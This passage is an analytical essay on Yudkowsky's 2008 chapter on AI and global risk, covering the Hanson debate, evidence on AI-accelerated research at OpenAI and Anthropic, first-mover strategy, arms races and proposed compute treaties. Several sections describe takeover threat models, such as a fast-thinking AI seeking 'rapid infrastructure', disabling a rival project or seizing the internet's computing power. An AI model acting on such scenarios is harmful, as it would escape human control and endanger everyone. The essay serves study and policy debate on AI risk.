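Yudkowsky also writes that people lack only the knowledge to build dangerous AI, since they already have the raw materials in their watches and dishwashers. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which need large, visible installations such as centrifuges. The most capable AI models turned out to need huge, visible data centres too. His claim could still come true as better methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of building a model of any given ability.

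### Hanson's objections

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote the book's chapter on social collapse, argued with Yudkowsky about whether machine intelligence would jump suddenly. They argued on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared, and MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013.

Hanson agreed that growth could speed up enormously. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial age. Farming therefore made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 65 times faster again. Another speedup on that scale would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought machine intelligence could cause it, most likely in the form of human brains copied into software.

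Hanson doubted that a single machine or a small team would outgrow everybody else. No one village of early farmers took over the world, because its neighbours could copy what it did. An AI project would depend on other people's countless innovations, and its own would leak out or be worth selling. To outgrow the rest, it would need improvements far larger than usual and very hard to copy. Hanson also doubted that a few insights into the design of minds would be enough, because he thought a capable mind needed a vast amount of detailed knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years entering common-sense facts by hand.

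Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's growth figures came from a world in which farming and industry changed what people did with their minds but the human brain stayed the same. He saw no reason for the trend to continue once machines could redesign minds. He also pointed out that chimpanzees got no share of the gains when human intelligence rose sharply. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on new abstractions, such as recursion and optimization, and should first test them on cases with known outcomes.

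Yudkowsky was right that a trend can break when its cause changes, which makes the old trend a poor guide. But this doesn't show that the new trend would be steeper or confined to a single project. So far, events have supported Hanson's view on copying. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their models were doing a growing share of their research, and neither had moved far ahead of the other. Hanson was also right that a capable machine would need enormous amounts of knowledge, but nobody had to type it in because a general learning method extracted it from text.

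Burtsev's model shows how an intelligence explosion could happen across several projects even if no single project could produce one alone. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's, together they reach 1.1, although neither would reach 1 alone. Hanson saw leaks and copying as the reason one project would not race ahead, but they could help push the whole industry past the threshold.

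### Thorstad and the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad mainly criticises Chalmers and Bostrom in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), but his complaint also applies to Yudkowsky's chapter. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him among the sceptics who think that arguments for an intelligence explosion often rely on poorly supported premises about rapidly accelerating growth. The growth premise is the fifth in Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky gives no estimate of k for AI and no reason why it should stay above 1.

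There are good reasons to expect it to fall. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research effort had risen while its productivity had declined across a range of industries, products and firms. Walsh quotes Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who called the growing difficulty of understanding intelligence a "complexity brake". The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that limits on self-improvement or diminishing returns would prevent a rapid escape from human control, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

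Progress can still speed up as problems get harder. If the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last one, but AI now does three times as much work in a month, the improvement will arrive in two-thirds of the time. *From Grind to Grasp* cites writing, printing and digital networks as examples, since they helped people share results and avoid repeating one another's work. The pace depends on whether research capacity grows faster than research difficulty, and neither Yudkowsky's analogy nor a general law of diminishing returns can show whether it will.

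Research also needs computers for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computers. If a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments, an AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the project's speed. But if a smarter researcher can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, the shortage limits progress much less.

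Yudkowsky gives three reasons for assuming that arbitrarily large jumps in intelligence are possible. He calls this the conservative assumption, he thinks it discourages people from building AI they don't understand, and he considers large jumps probable. Only the third reason is a prediction, since the first two could justify preparing for large jumps even if they were unlikely. He goes on to say that sharp jumps are the most likely outcome, but admits that he can't calculate this from a confirmed theory.

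### AI doing AI research

By 2026, companies could measure some of what Yudkowsky could only imagine. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined how the company's researchers used agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices.

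These figures have limits. Researchers changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. An agent may also run for a long time and produce little of value. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, highlights uneven results. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models).

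People still did the work that matters most to recursive self-improvement, deciding what to try. In September, OpenAI reported that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, and that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. But this may be changing. The researchers OpenAI interviewed said that people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the agents in coming up with ideas.

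The best evidence about the overall pace comes from Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. The Rundown AI gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

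METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

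Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress means making researchers far more than twice as fast. Part of the earlier progress came from bigger computers, and AI did not speed up their growth, so better methods had to supply all of the increase. If methods produced half to two-thirds of the earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

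New methods depend on experiments as well as labour. In her simple model the two are equally important, and the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Anthropic's researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times faster to make discovery 2 to 3 times faster. Since faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, she raises her rough estimate for late 2026 to 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

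If these estimates are even roughly right, AI has become very good at helping to build AI, and the first four premises of the argument look much stronger than they did in 2008. But Yudkowsky imagined an AI rewriting its own program, whereas models at Anthropic and OpenAI help a large organisation train their successors. Each generation therefore has to wait for experiments, training and human decisions, which is one reason the acceleration has shown up over the course of a year rather than a few days.

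The fifth premise remains uncertain, because faster research does not imply a multiplier above 1. A tool that doubled every researcher's productivity but never improved could double the pace of research once without starting an explosion. Burtsev points out that progress can be fast when R is below 1, and that R can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Epoch AI's finding about April 2024 is a useful warning, since new training methods nearly doubled the pace of progress while AI was doing little of the research.

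The sceptical evidence has a similar weakness. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that annual research and development spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. It concluded that companies were buying progress and that AI was not improving itself. But gains on an exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%, and progress can accelerate despite rising costs if research capacity rises faster. The paper also predates METR's findings about Anthropic by almost a year.

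Cotra gives some reason to think the gains are compounding. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI would have to help more and more just to keep progress at the doubled rate. She says that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period.

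To test this properly, outsiders would need to know how much each of several successive models sped up work on the next, and how much harder that work had become. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR also reported that many of the redacted findings had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

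## First movers and the choice of a strategy

A sudden jump in machine intelligence is more alarming if the machine could then do far more than a very clever person, as Yudkowsky thinks it could. He also thinks the first machine to make the jump might determine the future for everyone. His advice on strategy depends on these beliefs.

### A mind a million times faster

In his chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's book, Yudkowsky describes three ways in which people picture a superhuman AI, and he distrusts all three. Some imagine a human genius that patents inventions and makes money on the stock market. Others imagine a civilisation centuries ahead of ours. A third group imagines something as far above people as people are above wolves, which cannot understand how a gun works. If the first picture were right, a hostile AI would be little more dangerous than a hostile genius. Yudkowsky suspects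 that this picture is popular because it makes a good story with a villain the heroes can beat. He doubts that AI would cross the distance from amoeba to village idiot and then stop at human genius.

Even an AI that thought exactly like a person could be formidable if it thought a million times faster, a speed Yudkowsky considers physically possible. It would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and more than 19,000 years' worth in a week.

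A fast-thinking AI would at first have to act through slow human hands and machines. Yudkowsky compares this to human civilisation being locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. The people inside would put all their creativity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms. He argues that the AI would likewise look for what he calls rapid infrastructure, a means of acting on the world quickly and on a large scale. He thinks molecular nanotechnology would work, but allows that there may be other ways.

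However, faster thinking doesn't speed up physical experiments. If the AI needed 50 rounds of trial and error and each took a week, it would need almost a year no matter how fast it thought. Yudkowsky could answer that a better thinker needs fewer trials, but nobody knows how many fewer.

Yudkowsky writes that an unFriendly AI with rapid infrastructure would not need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. That would kill everyone unless the goal took account of what happened to people. In the chapter's best-known sentence, the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but it has other uses for the atoms in your body. (The 2006 draft has "does not hate you, nor does it love you".) In context, the sentence is as much about power as about indifference, because a weak machine could be just as indifferent to people and do nothing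 with their atoms. It is sometimes read as a remark about indifference only.

A Friendly AI would have the same power. Yudkowsky expects that it would do more than cure cancer, since an AI that learned to reprogram living cells could also deal with diabetes and obesity.

### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky uses the term "first-mover effect" for the case where the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the first mind to cross some threshold of ability. This requires assuming that an unFriendly AI that crosses the threshold first can wipe out humanity, and that a Friendly AI that does so can stop any later hostile AI from wiping out humanity or find some other way to keep people safe.

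Yudkowsky gives three examples of a first-mover advantage. An AI might begin improving itself and become superintelligent within weeks, before any other project reached the threshold for self-improvement. One of two nearly level AIs might get rapid infrastructure six hours before the other and use the time to disable its rival's research. Or the first AI to take over the internet's computing power might keep it from everyone else. He adds that humans were also first movers. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, but they have none of our technology because humans got there a little earlier.

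In each case, a lead of six hours or a year is enough only if the leader can turn it into control before it runs out. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), by StanislavKrym, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For one of them to become a first mover, its AI would have to go from a small lead to control within those few months. None has done so, but that is weak evidence against the effect, because the same would be true if no AI had yet reached the threshold.

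### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky classifies strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

- A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group to act in a certain way. The group might be a legislature, a country's voters or the members of the United Nations.
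- A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because one defector or a small group can cause it to fail catastrophically.

Yudkowsky considers unanimous strategies unworkable, although people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but they take decades of effort and some luck, and history books make them look easier than they are because they focus on the movements that succeeded. He considers local strategies usually the most plausible. Raising $100 million is hard, he writes, but vastly easier than changing world politics.

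Which strategy could work depends on what AI turns out to be able to do. Yudkowsky describes four possibilities.

| What one dangerous AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | A majority of them can protect people from a few unFriendly AIs | Majoritarian |
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | Just one, with help from human institutions, can hold off any number of unFriendly AIs | Local and easy |
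| The first AI past a threshold can wipe out humanity | The first AI past the threshold can prevent or defeat later hostile ones | Local and extremely difficult |
| A single AI can destroy humanity even if Friendly AIs try to protect it | None can stop people from building one AI after another | Unanimous, and therefore hopeless |

A majoritarian strategy suits a world like the one before nuclear and biological weapons, in which most people cooperated and the rest could do only limited damage. The easy local strategy might work if people could reliably recognise a Friendly AI and give it power that they could later take back.

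Yudkowsky compares the hopeless case to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. If each new AI independently had a 1% chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving 100 of them would be about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 would be less than 1%. For the same reason, he thinks building AIs that choose not to grow beyond a certain ability would not make humanity safe unless those AIs could stop other people from building AIs without that limit.

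Yudkowsky says that whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe is a natural fact, no more open to human decision than the speed of light. This is only partly true, because although nature may determine what a machine can do, people can affect how many others can build one. Governments can't change the physics of uranium, for example, but they have kept most people from obtaining enough of it for a bomb.

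### Why the first one had to be Friendly

Yudkowsky chooses the extremely difficult local strategy of making sure that the first AI past the threshold is Friendly. This strategy requires only one success, but it must come on the first try and before anyone less careful finishes.

Yudkowsky plans for a sudden jump in AI's intelligence partly because he thinks sharp jumps are likely. His other reason would hold even if they were unlikely. A plan designed for slow-growing AI fails catastrophically if there is a first-mover effect, whereas a plan designed for a sudden jump should still work if AI grows slowly. If no jump came, he would try to make the majority of AIs Friendly instead, and he expects that the earlier work would still be useful.

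The bridge comparison assumes that slow-growing AI would be the same kind of system as the AI Yudkowsky was preparing for. He had in mind programs that rewrite their own code and prove the changes correct. Language models don't work this way, so preparation for the hardest case may not apply to them.

The strategy would also let a small group make a decision for everyone else. A Friendly AI strong enough to prevent every rival from causing harm would be stronger than any government, and most people would have had no say in building it.

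### Why not wait for cleverer people?

Some people would rather enhance human intelligence first and let the enhanced humans deal with AI. Yudkowsky gave this idea a section in the 2006 draft, including a comparison that he left out of the printed chapter. He wrote that building a 747 from scratch is hard, but easier than scaling up a bird to the size of a 747. He added that it would even be easier to build the plane and then have it upgrade the bird.

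He aimed this at an extreme proposal to scan people's brains into computers neuron by neuron and then slowly make the copies more intelligent. Running such a copy would take far more useful computing power than a brain contains. By the time scanners were good enough, researchers would have had detailed pictures of working brain circuits for years. Improving the copy would also require an excellent understanding of how those circuits produce intelligence. Anyone with that computing power and knowledge could probably have built an AI already. The enhanced person might not stay sane either, since the brain did not evolve to be modified, and even a change in its chemical balance can cause serious mental illness.

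Milder methods of enhancing human intelligence would be easier but less useful. An average person whose IQ was raised to 140 could contribute nothing to the problem that very intelligent people alive today could not. Yudkowsky thought that only someone beyond the existing human range would make a real difference, and that such a person, if malicious, would also be a global catastrophic risk.

The bird analogy is a good argument against expecting scanned and improved minds to arrive before AI. It applies much less to drugs or genetic methods, and Yudkowsky admitted in the draft that an easier and safer technique might exist, in which case he said he might switch jobs. The printed chapter covers enhancement in a single, more cautious paragraph. There he grants that success in enhancing people would make Friendly AI easier, and claims only that enhancement is not necessarily safer or easier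 than Friendly AI, or possible to achieve first.

### Which technology should come first

Yudkowsky applies the same classification to technology in general. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one tends to require unanimity. He therefore advises people to ask which technologies they would like to arrive earlier or later, given their limited power to affect the order.

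Yudkowsky would greatly prefer Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology. He points out that guns appeared centuries before bullet-proof vests and that there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion, so planners' usual hope of developing defences against nanotechnology before weapons based on it may fail. A Friendly AI could help with such problems, but nanotechnology would not help anyone make AI Friendly. The enormous computers it made possible would let people build AI with less understanding, so even if a benign group of governments controlled the other dangers of nanotechnology perfectly, somebody might use one of those computers to produce an unFriendly AI by brute force.

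The preference for facing AI first holds "all else being equal", and the most important thing that might differ is how much time people have to learn about Friendly AI. Suppose people have a 20% chance of making AI Friendly if they face it now, that a Friendly AI would then deal with nanotechnology, and that they have a 70% chance of surviving nanotechnology without such help. If they faced nanotechnology first, and cheaper computers lowered their chance with AI to 15%, they would have about an 11% chance of surviving both (0.7 × 0.15), so facing AI first would be better. But if they used the intervening decades to raise their chance with AI to 50%, they would have a 35% chance of surviving both, and facing AI later would be better. These numbers are invented, but they show that the right order depends on how much people could learn about Friendly AI while they waited.

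### A plan that can start a race

If the outcome depends entirely on the first powerful AI, every group that trusts itself more than its rivals has a reason to hurry. For example, a project might believe that its AI has a 90% chance of being Friendly if the project works carefully and a 50% chance if it hurries, but that a hurrying rival's AI has only a 10% chance. The project might also have a 20% chance of finishing first if it works carefully and a 50% chance if it hurries.

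| The project's choice | Its estimate of the chance that the first AI is Friendly |
|---|---|
| Work carefully | (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 26% |
| Hurry | (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 30% |

So the project hurries. If the rival is really as competent and reasons the same way, both hurry, and the true chance of a Friendly AI is 50%. It would have been 90% if both had been careful.

Yudkowsky does not discuss this danger when he chooses his strategy, although he says that somebody must succeed before others build AI "to a lower standard". The Singularity Institute soon recognised the danger, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) recommended research on how to avoid an arms race, which the competitor "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed" might win.

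Similar reasoning is now common among people who build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues against stopping development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He calls his company's approach a race to the top, by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to make other companies adopt them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the approach works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

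### Controlling computers

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for doubting that governments could prevent AI by regulating supercomputers. "Yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop", he writes, and AI researchers would fight the rules "tooth and nail". The rules would also leave supercomputers with whoever was willing to break the law. He compares the situation with computers and AI to a world in which small amounts of enriched uranium already powered cars and ships before anyone had thought of a nuclear chain reaction.

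Yudkowsky's own premises support a stronger case for regulation than he allows. He counts any increase in available computing power as a net loss for safety. He also says he would not put much effort into fighting restrictions, since he does not expect "the good guys" to need supercomputers. Restrictions would therefore have slowed careless projects more than careful ones, but he had no reason to think they could be enforced.

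Software is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty, but AI hardware passes through a few companies. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces. The draft would require countries to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors could monitor. It would also ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. At a realistic speed of about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second per chip, 16 H100s would take roughly five years to reach that limit.

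MIRI says that about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had already used more than ten times the limit by 2025. So the treaty would forbid companies from training again at a scale they had already passed, as well as from going further.

Yudkowsky's remark about laptops still has some force. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after two years a permitted training run could match one that once needed nine times as much. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training and better chips. This restriction is much harder to check, because research can be done on a few computers or on paper.

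### From building Friendly AI to calling for a halt

In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues still described Friendly AI as the Singularity Institute's primary approach. They thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because people stood to gain so much from AI and because it would give such a great advantage to whoever had it.

The institute, by then called MIRI, had reversed its priorities by the time of its *April 2024 newsletter* (2024). It would still support some technical research, but its "new top priority" was public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to hold back the most advanced AI for a very long time.

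Yudkowsky and Soares reject the old plan in the online material for their 2025 book. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* responds to people who want well-intentioned developers to keep the lead. "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest," it says, arguing that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first because nobody understands the machines well enough to control the result.

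Yudkowsky's later position keeps much of the 2008 argument. He still thinks that a single AI could destroy humanity, and he never thought that good intentions were enough to make one Friendly. But he gave up hope that a small group could learn how to do it before somebody else built a dangerous machine. Without that hope, there is no reason to pursue the extremely difficult local strategy, and stopping everyone becomes the main alternative, even though the chapter said that halting a technology tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy".

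MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that would not require unanimity. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join later. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while keeping current, safe uses of AI available. According to MIRI's later summary, members could impose sanctions on any country or group if there was credible evidence that it was trying to develop superintelligence. As a last resort, they could carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. A majority would try to keep the number of people able to defect very small and to stop those who tried.

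This is a serious answer to the chapter's objection, but it depends on the coalition finding defectors in time and being willing to act. Attacking another country's data centre could also start a war. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that it would be hard for inspectors to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

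Yudkowsky's main objection to human enhancement in 2006 was that it would arrive too late to affect AI. That would be much less likely if governments held AI back for decades.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

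A company can delay its own training without anyone's permission, but the delay is a local strategy in Yudkowsky's sense only if the company uses the time to make its model safe and still finishes first, because a local strategy has to complete a task. If there is a first-mover effect, a careful company that waits too long lets a less careful one win.

Amodei's reasons are mostly majoritarian. He wants other companies to copy good practices, and he wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators and limit the pace of AI development for everyone. The delay is best classified as a local act in support of a majoritarian strategy, so its value depends more on whether others follow than on what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

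A few weeks earlier, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving had proposed a stronger way to achieve this in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). One leading company would stop its work on more capable AI, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the pause did not persuade others to join. Such a pause puts pressure on rivals because their actions affect how long it lasts, but Anthropic announced no such condition.

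Critics think the company's measures are too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

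Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop.

Their criticism is convincing if the aim is to gain enough time to solve the whole problem. A precedent can matter more than the days it gains, but only if other companies or governments act on it, and by early December it was too soon to tell whether they would.

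### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is much easier to classify. From January 2027, it will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Yudkowsky described almost the same law in 2008 as an example of a majoritarian strategy. He suggested that legislators could require researchers to report publicly how they planned to keep AI Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. He thought such laws would not prevent every mistake but might be enough if most AIs turned out Friendly and the rest could do only limited harm.

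The Act makes the same assumption. It does not cover a small developer with a powerful model, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it does cover. The reporting rule is useful for failures that leave officials time to respond. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 8,200 years of thinking in 72 hours, so the rule would offer little protection against the kind of first mover Yudkowsky feared.

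## How reviewers and later scholars used the chapter

Yudkowsky's arguments first reached other scholars through reviews of the whole book, and later through textbooks and papers that cited his chapter. Some of those writers used his reasoning, and others only mentioned his name.

### What reviewers made of it

Seth Baum, then in the geography department at Pennsylvania State University, reviewed the 22 chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks* in two pages of the journal *Risk Analysis* (Baum 2009). He gave AI one sentence, about as much as he gave climate change or pandemics. He wrote that AI was "very difficult to assess" and might eventually destroy humanity or, if it was Friendly, protect it from all the other risks. This sums up the chapter's title fairly well, but Baum did not discuss any of Yudkowsky's arguments or say whether they had convinced him.

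Near the end of his review, Baum wrote that he was "particularly glad" that the editors had included "exotic" risks such as AI and nanotechnology, which had no strong research institutions behind them. He thought their likelihood was very hard to estimate and that people might ignore them at their peril. These are reasons to cover AI in the book, regardless of the quality of Yudkowsky's chapter. Baum also complained that several chapters had missing references and that some were "clearly more authoritative than others". He did not say which, so the remark is not evidence for or against the AI chapter.

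Peter McCluskey gave a much more definite judgement in *Book review*, published on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in September 2008. He called the AI chapter "probably the most important" in the book, because few of the people trying to create an AI seemed to understand the possibilities it described. Unlike Baum, he also criticised its reasoning, finding some of Yudkowsky's claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible. But he thought the argument required only that the first mover have an important advantage, and that this advantage depended only weakly on how fast AI would improve.

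He was right that the argument does not depend on a takeover within hours or days, but speed matters more than he allowed. Suppose one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If its AI takes two weeks to gain control of the world, the rival has no time to catch up. If it takes two years, the rival will have an equally powerful AI for the last 21 months, and the lead may matter little. A slow takeover can still succeed if the lead is long or if rivals cannot copy what the leader has done, but the argument then depends on those conditions.

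Yudkowsky was mostly worried about mistakes by well-meaning researchers. Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University who reviewed the book for the *American Spectator*, seems to have had a different danger in mind. Treder (2009) published extracts from the review in *American Spectator reviews Catastrophic Risks*. Lerner called the essays "learned and generally balanced". He grouped AI with genetic engineering and nanotechnology as young fields that might produce weapons far more powerful than anything people could then conceive, and he worried about rogue scientists and angry teenagers getting hold of them. He also imagined a "supercharged computer" enslaving people or controlling their minds. Treder, who had co-written the book's chapter on nanotechnology, complained that Lerner's doubts about global warming took up too much of the review, but he did not object to the treatment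 of AI.

The website for Bostrom and Ćirković's book quotes *Nature*'s reviewer, who called it "a mine of peer-reviewed information" on the great risks facing this and future generations. A bookseller's page quotes the *Natural Hazards Observer*, which described the book as "risk assessment meets science fiction". Neither quotation mentions AI. "Science fiction" may refer partly to Yudkowsky's chapter, but it could also refer to the chapter on how the universe will end.

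The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford drew up its own guide for newcomers, *Literature on GCR*. It has 16 items on asteroids and four on AI: a 1993 magazine article by the novelist Vernor Vinge, a 1998 paper by Bostrom, a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, and Yudkowsky's chapter. Of the four, only the chapter has an asterisk, but so do the book's chapters on asteroids, pandemics, climate change, insurance and much else, so the asterisk is not a special recommendation. The length of the AI list is more informative, because it shows how little there was to read on the subject in 2008.

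### Passing and substantive citations

Citations are harder to interpret than reviews, because a scholar can cite a chapter without using anything in it. A passing citation only names the chapter, as an example of some kind of work or as the origin of a term. A substantive citation uses, restates or disputes one of its arguments. Readers can tell them apart by imagining the text without the reference and whatever the writer took from the chapter. If the text would lose a reason or claim that the writer relies on, rather than only a name, the citation is substantive.

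Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) cite the chapter in passing, as is typical, in their paper on safety engineering for general AI. They cite it as the source for Friendly AI in a list of proposals meant to address society's concerns about advanced machines. They then complain that most research on machine ethics only argues about which existing school of ethics to put into a machine, whether Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish, and that this research deals with machines of roughly human intelligence or below.

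Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite the chapter in both ways. They first cite it, with eight other works, for the claim that a very powerful AI with goals unlike ours could be disastrous. They could drop any one of the nine without weakening the claim.

Later they consider a machine that works out general ethical principles from particular cases. They reject this for a superintelligent machine, and cite Yudkowsky when they give their two reasons:

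1. The machine may learn the wrong principle, because the cases used to train it and the cases used to check it share some accidental pattern.
2. A superintelligent machine will create circumstances so new that no earlier case could have prepared it for them.

This citation is substantive because their objection consists of these two reasons. They illustrate the objection with the story of the army's neural network and the tanks, but they quote Dreyfus's 1992 version rather than Yudkowsky's.

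Muehlhauser and Helm then conclude that "goal system designs must be explicit to be safe", which is a stronger claim than the argument supports. A fault in one way of learning goals does not make it safe to write goals down, and most of their paper argues that human values are too complex for anyone to specify easily. Their solution is to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer, an idea they credit to a 2004 work by Yudkowsky.

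Other parts of Muehlhauser and Helm's paper resemble the chapter without citing it. They use "machine superoptimizer" instead of "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with modesty, honesty and other good qualities. Yudkowsky had introduced "optimization process" for a similar reason, but they take their definition of intelligence from another AI researcher, Shane Legg. They also cite Barrett and Keil's experiment directly, though they worked at Yudkowsky's institute and almost certainly knew that he had used the same material. Citation counts can therefore understate how much colleagues draw on one another's work, although everyone at the institute may also have shared these ideas.

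### Russell and Norvig's textbook

Many more students probably learned of the chapter from a textbook than from *Global Catastrophic Risks* itself. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* was used at 1,200 universities, according to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, and was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science. The 2009 edition has a section on the ethics and risks of AI. Russell and Norvig give one or two paragraphs each to five risks, such as unemployment and the loss of accountability, and three and a half pages to a sixth, that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race.

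They describe three ways in which an AI could do great harm. It might be wrong about the state of the world, like a missile defence system that detects an attack when there is none and launches a counterattack. Its makers might choose a bad goal, such as minimising human suffering, which it could achieve by killing everyone. Or it might develop behaviour that nobody intended as it learns. They consider this third danger the most serious and the only one unique to AI, and they cite Yudkowsky while discussing it.

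By their account, he wants designers to build in friendliness from the start, accept that their designs may be flawed, and expect the machine to learn and change. The citation is substantive and accurate as far as it goes. They also say that he "goes into more detail about how to design a Friendly AI", but he spends far more of the chapter on the ways people misunderstand the problem than on design.

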